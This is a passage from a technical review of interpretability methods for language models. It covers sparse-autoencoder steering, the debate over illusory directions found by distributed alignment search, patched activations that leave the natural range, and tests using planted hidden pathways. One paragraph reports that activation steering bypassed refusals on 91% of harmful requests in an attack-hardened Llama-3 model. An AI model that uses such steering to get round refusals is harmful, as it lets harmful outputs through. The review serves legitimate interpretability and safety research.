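| Type of autoencoder | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
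| Fixed number of active features (Top-K) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The sum covers seven to nine unintended changes, depending on the concept. At a selectivity of 0.3, the average unintended change is therefore about 40% as large as the intended one. Some individual features scored much better than the averages. The best was a sparse shift feature in Pythia-70M, which scored 1.29.

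Sparse shift autoencoders weren't consistently more selective than ordinary ones, despite their guarantee. When its assumptions hold, the guarantee covers how activations represent concepts, but not what later layers do after an intervention. The interventions were also large, which may have added to the side effects.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once, and the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. So the features hardly interact, but that doesn't make them selective, because each can still change more than one concept. If one feature raises positive sentiment by 3 and past tense by 1, and another raises past tense by 2 and positive sentiment by 0.5, steering both raises positive sentiment by 3.5 and past tense by 3. Researchers who have measured each feature's effects can use this additivity to predict side effects, and perhaps to cancel them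 with a second feature.

### How much identification a task needs

A representation that mixes its concepts may still be good enough for some purposes. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues propose matching the guarantee to the task:

| Task | Weakest guarantee proposed | What may remain mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying inputs | Affine | Any concepts, by an invertible linear map and a shift |
| Steering | Blockwise | Coordinates within one concept's subspace |
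| Editing knowledge | Elementwise | Nothing, though order and scale may be unknown |

A linear classifier does not need the concepts to be separated. If it computes w · c from the true concepts c, the weights wM⁻¹ give the same answer from an invertible mixture Mc. Steering needs more separation, because moving along one coordinate of a mixture could change several concepts. But if sentiment occupies two coordinates and tense a third, a researcher can still change sentiment without changing tense when only the two sentiment coordinates are mixed. Editing needs the most separation, because if one subspace holds both a country's capital and its currency, an editor who wants to change only the capital has to separate the two.

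Mueller and colleagues' results fit this ordering. Simple classifiers could read every concept from their SAE features, but steering with one feature at a time had side effects. Joshi and colleagues leave open how weak a guarantee can be and still support steering. The low selectivity scores suggest that the answer also depends on how the rest of the network responds.

Other researchers doubt that identification should be the goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which it can test today and which should indicate progress towards a goal it can't yet test. Nanda also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these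 fail.

Much of the evidence on SAEs supports this advice. A plain prompt steers better than SAEs on AxBench, and probes often match known concepts more closely than SAE features do. Reconstruction error and label scores alone would not have shown either result.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. The probe that predicts refusal by detecting harmfulness could be such a case. Yi and colleagues point out more generally that two models can agree under every observed condition and still disagree under a new one. Researchers can use identifiability theory to work out what must be true for a result to carry over, and check that before relying on the result.

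A theorem is more useful when researchers can't test the conditions they care about. If a company wants a chatbot to sound more formal, it can try a steering vector on thousands of ordinary conversations, and a theorem would add little. If it wants to detect a kind of deception that no model has yet shown, no proxy task will include the real case, so it needs some other reason to expect the detector to transfer. A theorem provides one only if its assumptions hold, and researchers can't fully verify that a model represents every relevant concept linearly. Other assumptions are easier to check. For example, before trying to steer sentiment without changing the topic, a researcher can look for training pairs in which only one of them changed.

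## Learned directions that produce effects the model does not

Many sparse autoencoder features have little effect on a model's output, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses a direction because patching it changes the output. That direction may have no such effect when the model runs normally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network small enough to check by hand.

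### The illusion in a three-unit network

The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The network copies its input to its output through h3. Makelov and colleagues call h1 disconnected because the output does not depend on it. They call h2 dormant because it is 0 for every input, although changing it would change the output.

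A base input of 1 gives the hidden state h_b = (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives h_s = (5, 0, 5). Patching along a unit vector v adds [v · (h_s − h_b)]v to the base state.

| Direction patched | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch produces the source's output without changing h3. The two inputs differ in h1, and because the direction combines h1 with h2, the patch adds half of that difference to h2, which has a weight of 2 in the output. From the outputs alone, a researcher would have no reason to prefer h3.

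Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, the task on which Sutter and colleagues later tested Pythia. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this information. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seems to contribute little. The team trained one DAS direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They scored each patch by how much it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A score above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

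| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction behaves like the one in the small network. Copying the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right answer, but copying only its component along one direction removes almost half of that preference. Most of this effect depends on a part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. Many such parts exist because the MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to only 768 outputs. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't require anything the layer has learned.

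They also found directions in the larger GPT2-XL that change a fact, for example making "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP activation. In layers 20 to 35, a common method of editing facts in a model's weights had nearly the same effect as intervening on one such direction. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not located them.

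### Whether the effect is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first object to the test. In the small network, h3 is clearly the right direction, but it has a disconnected part, since raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

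By the same calculation, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the test would favour the wrong direction. But the result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues patch the whole line it lies on, which is equivalent to rescaling it to unit length. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss of effect, but in this network it removes that loss for both directions. The output depends only on 2h2 + h3, so removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves the same line. The test therefore can't single out h3 in this network, with or without rescaling.

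Wu and colleagues also consider the language-model evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They add that a logit score can look large when behaviour hardly changes. For example, the score is about 50% if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects this size would together change the answer. The gap between −8% and 46.7%, measured on test sentences with new names and templates, still needs an explanation.

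The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may not work for any other facts, and its effect is consistent with the uninteresting algorithm "give the source's answer".

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of a mechanism. In the small network, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 moves the output from 1 to −3, the opposite of what (1, 1, 0)/√2 does. So one could say that h1 and h2 hold two copies of the input whose effects cancel. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case in a language model as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues concede that the choice of coordinates in their small network is arbitrary, but they doubt that real models contain many such cancelling pairs, partly because random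 weights produce the same effect and partly because almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain one.

More patching between the same inputs can't decide this, because "dormant" and "cancelling" describe the same numbers in different coordinates. A better test would be to look for ordinary inputs that activate the dormant direction. If there are any, the pathway is part of how the model works. Otherwise, it has an effect only when someone edits the activations. In the small network, h2 is 0 for every input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) lists this as an open question for language models.

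### How a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz instead measure how much of a learned direction's effect the network itself produces at the patched location. Their reference is whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at that location from the source run. This transfers everything the network computed there and involves no training that could favour a larger effect.

Let D be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output, here the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. To first order, moving the state by v changes the output by w · v. The two kinds of patch therefore have these effects:

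Whole state: w · D

One direction, with unit vector d: (w · d)(d · D)

If d₁, d₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors that together span the space, then

Σ_i (w · d_i)(d_i · D) = w · D

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect exceeds the whole's if and only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, where the calculation is exact, h3 contributes 4, (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes 4 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4. These add up to 4, the effect of the whole state.

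To see how large a part's effect can be, let w and D be unit vectors at an angle θ. The whole state has an effect of cos θ. A direction at an angle φ from D towards w has an effect of

cos φ · cos(θ − φ) = ½[cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)]

The direction's effect is largest when φ = θ/2, halfway between the two vectors, where it equals (1 + cos θ)/2. When θ = 60°, the whole state has an effect of 0.5 and the best direction has an effect of 0.75, so the rest of the state must contribute −0.25.

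If D = (1, 0) and w = (0.5, 0.87), the best direction is (0.87, 0.5), and patching along it moves the base state by (0.75, 0.43). The source and base states have the same second coordinate, but the patch changes it. Because the output is sensitive to that coordinate, the patch adds an effect that copying the whole state would not. When D and w are at 90°, copying the whole state has no effect, while patching along the best direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the pure form of the illusion, where D is the disconnected direction and w is the dormant one.

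In the network of Makelov and colleagues, the angle is about 72°. Their illusory direction happens to match the whole state's effect exactly, but the direction halfway between D and w has the largest effect. It would take the output from 1 to about 9.3, far past the source's output of 5.

A learned direction d usually has to work for many pairs of inputs. Its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the symmetric part of the average of wDᵀ. Patching the whole state has an average effect equal to the sum of M's eigenvalues. The best single direction has an average effect equal to the largest eigenvalue, which can be smaller than the sum. For example, suppose that w = D within each of two pairs, that these vectors have length 1, and that the vectors for one pair are perpendicular to those for the other. Patching the whole state then has an average effect of 1, but no single direction has an average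 effect above ½. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked all their first-order results in the proof language Lean.

### Changing only the objective

The usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, so training still favours a larger effect after the patch has matched what the network does. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this loss with a squared error that is smallest when the patch has the same effect as replacing the whole input, using the same model, data and starting directions for both.

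The first experiments patched the last layer's output at the final token. The model computes its next word from this state alone, so copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. T denotes this total effect. The experiments covered 1,168 combinations of a model and a task, across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In 1,124 of these combinations, some single direction had an effect reliably above T. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124, and its median effect ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T, depending on the model. With squared error, the effect was typically within 3% of T.

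The second result is not surprising, because a loss aimed at T should end up near T whenever some direction can reach it. The stronger evidence is that the geometry predicted how far DAS could overshoot. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change of state and the readout direction was about 80°. At that angle, the formula predicts that the best direction has about 3.4 times the effect of the whole state. Angles measured on training data predicted the largest effect on test data with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These errors exclude Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its final logits and so departs further from the first-order theory.

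The exceptions also fit the explanation. Of the 28 cases in which cross-entropy DAS did not exceed T, 27 came from tasks whose base answer, "ever", was already very improbable. Making an improbable word even less likely barely lowers the cross-entropy loss, although it raises the log odds.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested whether a second difference between the inputs could explain the excess. Some of the subject–verb agreement pairs changed the noun as well as its number, such as "minister" to "senators". If the change of noun counteracted the change of number, the whole state's effect would look too small. New pairs that changed only the number still gave an excess in all 84 combinations of task and model.

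In earlier layers, one word's state carries only part of the information, so the effect of patching the whole state may not reach T. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this effect at 18,221 places in six small models, each place being one part of a sentence at one layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14T. All the places were in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as less prone to illusions.

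Much of this excess depends on changes in attention. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one task contrasts reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" with negative versions. Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 has an effect of 0.09T, while patching the DAS direction there has an effect of 0.86T. The DAS patch makes the final word attend more to the verb, while copying the whole state barely increases that attention. When all later attention weights are fixed at their values from the unpatched run, the DAS effect falls to 0.09T. Across all the places, fixing attention removed 58% of the total excess but only about 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching.

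The squared error with a target of T also gave too large an effect in these layers, by a median of 0.09T. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the target to each place's own whole-state effect. But the first-order theory is less accurate here. At 4,894 places, at least one trained direction had an effect above the predicted maximum, mostly through attention.

### Ranking methods by effect size

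Inflated effects matter most when researchers use effect size to choose between methods. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks, such as continuing "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method supplied one direction at each place in the model, and the score measured how far patching that direction moved the log odds towards the source input's answer.

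DAS was the only method trained on the model's output. To find out how much this helped, Arora and colleagues repeated the tasks with arbitrary answers, such as "dog" for one type of sentence and "give" for the other. A method's selectivity is its original score minus its score on these control tasks. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model:

| Method | Score | Selectivity |
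|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS scored almost three times as high as the probe, but the probe was more selective. Arora and colleagues concluded that access to the outputs probably accounts for much of DAS's advantage.

A control task can show that a method is flexible, but not how large an effect the network itself produces at a given place. CausalGym also published scores for whole-state patching, which Tanyel and Ayvaz used as the reference. The median ratio of DAS's score to the whole-state score was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of the nine model sizes. The other methods rarely scored higher than whole-state patching.

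They also found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. When they re-ran these tasks on five model sizes with the error corrected, the difference-of-means score rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%. Retrained DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching. The error had made the simpler methods look worse than they were, but it didn't cause DAS to outscore whole-state patching.

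The comparison left some of CausalGym's other conclusions intact. Arora and colleagues had traced how Pythia-1b carries the negation in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" from "No" through later words, so that it continues the sentence with "any". Patching the whole state showed the same path. But DAS also gave an effect above T at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where patching the whole state gave at most 0.06T.

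Interchange intervention accuracy can fail to show that patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, because it doesn't measure how far a patch moves the log odds once the answer has changed. If patching the whole state already changes every answer, a direction that moves the log odds three times as far gets the same score.

### Comparing a learned effect with the whole state

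Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Copy the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer. Take the larger effect that the place contributes.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
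3. If the learned direction has an effect but the whole state has none, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention fixed. Apart from training the direction, the check takes at most five patched runs per test pair. Here are four of their examples from Qwen2.5-0.5B, in multiples of T:

| Place | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Learned effect with attention fixed |
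|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 (another sentence) | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

The excess at "cherished" comes mostly from attention. At the final state, the excess comes only from the choice of direction, because no later layers remain to apply attention. In the last row, the learned direction has an effect where the whole state has almost none, and attention accounts for little of that effect.

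The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction is the right one. In the small network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state, so the check would flag an excess. Yet Makelov and colleagues had good evidence for that direction. They found that it was close to the direction that later attention heads read, and that its effect remained after they removed the part those heads ignore.

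The whole-state effect can also be small when the model does use the feature. The reference replaces at most two parts of the sentence at once, so if any one of three words is enough to produce a plural verb, it would miss the effect of all three. It also copies every difference between the two inputs. If two of those differences have opposite effects on the output, the total may be near zero even though the model uses both, so the check needs pairs that differ only in the feature under study.

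The theory covers perpendicular parts of a state, but the features of a sparse autoencoder generally aren't perpendicular, so their effects need not add up to the effect of the whole state. Researchers can still compare such a feature with whole-state patching, but they can't use the formula to predict its largest possible excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested only base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and in the earlier layers they patched only one direction at a time.

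## Patched states outside the model's natural range

Most patches combine part of an activation from one run with the rest of an activation from another. This may create a state that the network never produces on ordinary inputs, much as the marginal rule can produce a record of a husband who has never married. Later layers' responses to such a state may be poor evidence of how the model normally works.

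### Why patches leave the natural distribution

Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r around zero. A source activation at (r, 0) and a base activation at (0, r) both lie on the edge of the disc. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the most distant natural activations.

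In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant, Simon Jerome Han and colleagues work out which shapes a set of activations can have if patching never leaves the set. Suppose that copying any coordinates from one activation in the set into another always gives an activation in the set. Then the set must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take individually, because patching can bring those values together one at a time. If the set is also convex, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Correlated coordinates don't fill such a box. DAS can rotate the axes to line up with a tilted box, but rotation doesn't help if the set is a disc.

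Grant and colleagues then measured the problem in language models. They used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. From the distance between intervened and natural activations, they subtracted the distance between two sets of natural ones. They did this for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching (steering with a difference of averages), in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
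- SAE reconstructions, in the same model.
- Boundless DAS, in a replication of its original experiment on a Llama-based model.

All three methods produced activations that diverged from the natural ones, even though mean-difference patching and DAS change the model's answers as intended. Grant and colleagues add that the divergence doesn't make the original papers' claims wrong.

Copying a whole activation keeps the patched location natural, because some prompt produced that state. But the rest of the run comes from the base prompt, so later layers may receive a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose a later layer multiplies a component's output, m, by a signal, b, that bypasses the component. Both m and b are 1 on the base prompt and 3 on the source prompt. Copying the source's m into the base run raises the later layer's output from 1 to 3, a change of 2. Copying the base's m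 into the source run lowers it from 9 to 3, a change of 6.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the gap between these changes, here 4, an interaction effect. They prove that its maximum size grows with the distance between the two prompts' activations, and that it disappears if later layers simply add the two signals. In GPT-2 Small, the two directions of patching ranked attention heads almost identically on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word (rank correlation 0.996). On indirect object identification, where the prompts differ more, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15.

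### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the next layer computes only h1 − h2, adding 1 to both coordinates has no effect. Divergence can also be harmless along a coordinate the next layer uses. Suppose that layer uses only the sign of h2, and natural activations include (5, 3) and (1, 1) but never (5, 1). Patching h2 from (1, 1) into (5, 3) produces (5, 1), which gives the same output as (5, 3) because h2 is still positive.

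Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, or if it changes behaviour in situations the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues illustrate the first case with a small network that has three units:

u1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations. Mean-difference patching adds the class-A average minus the class-B average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class-B activations.

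| Activation | h | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to "A". The first does so entirely through u3, which is 0 for every natural activation. The second does so through u1, which also produces the answer for one of the natural class-A activations. Both patched states are the same distance from the nearest natural activation, about 0.87, so we can't tell from that distance which patch used u3.

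Grant and colleagues suggest projecting a patched state back onto the region between natural class-A activations. Here both patched states land on the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0 and the effect disappears. They take this to confirm that divergence caused the effect. But the midpoint is itself an unnatural state, and the network doesn't output "A" there, so the projection removes the second patch's effect too. Holding u3 at 0 is a cleaner test. It lowers the sum for the first patched state from 0.5 to 0 and leaves the second at 0.25.

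To illustrate untested behaviour, they add a third answer, "C", which depends on u3 and on a value from the context. After the first patch, the network answers "A" when the context value is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. On natural activations, the network answers "C" only when the context value is above 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only with context values below 0.75 would miss the switch to "C".

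### Harm depends on the claim

In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues contrast two claims a researcher might make after a successful patch: "we have found a pathway that does X" and "we have found the pathway that does X". The first patch above supports only the first claim, because u3 can produce the answer "A" but the network never uses u3 on natural inputs. An engineer who only wants to control a model may not mind if steering works through a hidden pathway, as long as it works in every situation where she plans to use it.

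Whether a prompt can produce a given activation also matters for safety tests. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. Prompts are finite sequences of tokens, so they can produce only countably many of the activations in a continuous space. The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision.

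Exact reachability is too strict a test of whether a state is natural, since moving an activation by even a billionth of its length would usually make it fail. But the theorem shows why successful steering doesn't prove that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. In one Llama-3 model trained to resist attacks on its activations, steering got past refusals on 91% of harmful requests, while forcing the reply to begin with "Here" never did. The steering result matters more to a company that publishes its model's weights than to one that offers only a chat window. Forcing the first word is just one attack, so other prompts might still succeed.

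### Keeping patched states close to natural ones

One way to reduce divergence is to add a penalty for it when training the patch. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, introduced the counterfactual latent loss for comparing two networks when researchers can't intervene on one of them, as with a brain. Grant and colleagues apply it to DAS:

1. Work out which values the algorithm's variables should have after the patch.
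2. Collect natural activations from inputs where the variables already have those values, and average them to get h_CL.
3. Penalise the difference between the patched state, ĥ, and this average:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ (ĥ · h_CL) / (‖ĥ‖ ‖h_CL‖)

4. Train on L_DAS + εL_CL, where ε sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, if a patch should make both "a = b" and "c = d" false, h_CL is the average activation over inputs for which both are already false.

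In the Boundless DAS experiment, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Grant and colleagues also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the coordinates assigned to the algorithm's variables, using artificial activations with ten classes and two coordinates that mattered. Training on this loss alone, instead of the usual DAS loss, reduced the earth mover's distance along those coordinates from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was above 99% with both losses.

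The new loss also gave better results when the coordinates were learned on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. These runs used different losses as well as different random seeds, so this doesn't establish that divergence itself caused the lower accuracy.

Grant and colleagues point out that the penalty reduces harmless divergence as well as the pernicious kind, and isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways. The penalty's target can also be unnatural. In the three-unit network, the average of the class-A activations is the midpoint, which the network doesn't classify as A.

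Other researchers try to follow the shape of the natural distribution more closely. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) trains a diffusion model on activations and uses it to move steered states back towards natural ones. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering along a curve fitted to natural activations kept a model's predictions closer to the intended distribution than steering in a straight line did.

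### Checking the distance at the patched location

Researchers can also leave the patch as it is and report how far it moved the activation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports this for Gemma 3. After each type of intervention, the cosine similarity to the original activation was above 0.99, and the length was between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original. The middle 90% of similarities between pairs of natural activations ran from 0.997 to 1.000, so a similarity just above 0.99 would fall outside that range. Stronger evidence comes from interventions at other positions, which caused similar shifts without the same effect on behaviour. That makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that only one position can activate.

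*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, automates a similar check. It measures the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much natural activations vary along it, and flags any patched state whose distance is above 2. It then labels a flagged state pernicious if the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect, and harmless otherwise.

Taken literally, the distance threshold is far too low for activations with many dimensions. A typical draw from a 768-dimensional normal distribution has a Mahalanobis distance of about √768, or 28, so the library would flag almost every natural activation with that many dimensions. The second step is also flawed because a large effect can come from the model's normal mechanism. Both patches in the three-unit network would count as pernicious if the distance check flagged them.

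### Planting hidden pathways

To test whether any check can identify pernicious patches, researchers need examples where they already know whether the patch is pernicious. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created some by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their benchmark's two tasks are subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

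Each planted unit reads the input x to a later layer and computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

where u is a fixed direction and b is slightly more than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore always 0 on those prompts, and the model's answers to them stay the same. A patch that pushes x far enough along u activates the unit, which then changes the output.

Liu and Chen used four kinds of pathway. The first had new units that affected the answer directly. The second worked through one existing neuron, and the third through 64. The fourth changed 128 existing neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual.

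Liu and Chen could tell whether a patch depended on the planted pathways by switching them off and repeating the patch. They call a patch a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, location and pathway.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test, hidden-pathway contribution (HPC), doesn't use these labels. It measures how much of a patch's effect remains when later neurons have to stay within their natural ranges:

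1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and group the runs by answer. For each later MLP neuron, record the range of its values at the final token for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Apply the patch, and record the answer and the logit difference between the two possible answers, LD.
3. Apply the patch again, but clamp each later neuron to its range for that answer. A value above the range becomes the top of the range, and a value below it becomes the bottom. Work through the layers in order, so that each receives the clamped output of the ones before it.
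4. Record the new logit difference, LD_clamped, and compute

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD on ordinary prompts|

Suppose a patch gives a logit difference of 3, clamping changes it to −1, and a typical natural decision margin is 4. Then HPC is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, which means clamping has reduced the patch's effect by as much as a typical margin. In the three-unit network, clamping would remove the effect of the first patch and leave the effect of the second unchanged.

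Liu and Chen scored each test by its AUROC, which here is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a random wrong-mechanism success than to a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. These are the ranges across the four models on the gender task:

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Clamping after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
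| New units | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| 128 neurons, all in range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

Scores below 0.5 in the distance column mean that wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. A second measure, the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations, also scored below chance on this task. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on subject–verb agreement. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

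The mix of interventions probably contributed to this result, because Liu and Chen multiplied some patches by up to 5, which put many genuine successes far from natural activations too. When they included failed patches and used the surface-based distance to identify patches in which the planted pathways supplied most of the decision, it scored between 0.53 and 0.84. Distance therefore gave some information about whether a pathway was active, but not about which successful patches to trust.

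Clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on both tasks for the first three kinds of pathway. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check, because the pathways push individual units out of range, which the test is designed to detect. For the new units, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how they defined the correct answer.

The fourth kind is harder for the same reason that (r, r) is a problem on the disc. Each coordinate of that point is within its natural range of −r to r, so clamping the coordinates separately does not move it. Clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models across both tasks. In GPT-2, it scored 0.94 on agreement but 0.54 on gender.

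Liu and Chen therefore tried projecting each later layer's activation onto a surface fitted through its 30 nearest natural neighbours before clamping. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen on agreement. It didn't help enough on the gender task in Qwen (0.48) or GPT-2 (0.57), so they still consider such pathways an open problem.

### When training finds the planted pathway

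The planted pathways also let Liu and Chen test whether DAS would learn to use them instead of the model's own mechanism, which a high IIA would not have shown. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of successful DAS patches relied mostly on the first three kinds of pathway. On the agreement task, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

In GPT-2, they then added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers, whereas the counterfactual latent loss penalizes it at the patched location. For the first three kinds of pathway on the gender task, the penalty reduced the share of successful patches that relied mostly on them from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

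The penalty was much less effective when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions that carry most of the genuine signal. This restricted version succeeded less often with the penalty, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on gender still relied mostly on the same kinds of pathway.

### Signs of hidden pathways in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on models without planted pathways, adding indirect object identification as a third task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. They counted a successful patch as relying on out-of-range activity if its HPC was above 1. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of any standard method's successful patches met this criterion on any task, and none did in the main runs on Qwen.

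Restricted DAS, for which Liu and Chen excluded the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the direction along which activations varied most, gave a different result in Qwen. In Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes across the three tasks relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender did. All of these occurred at the final token and involved normally active neurons that had gone beyond their usual range.

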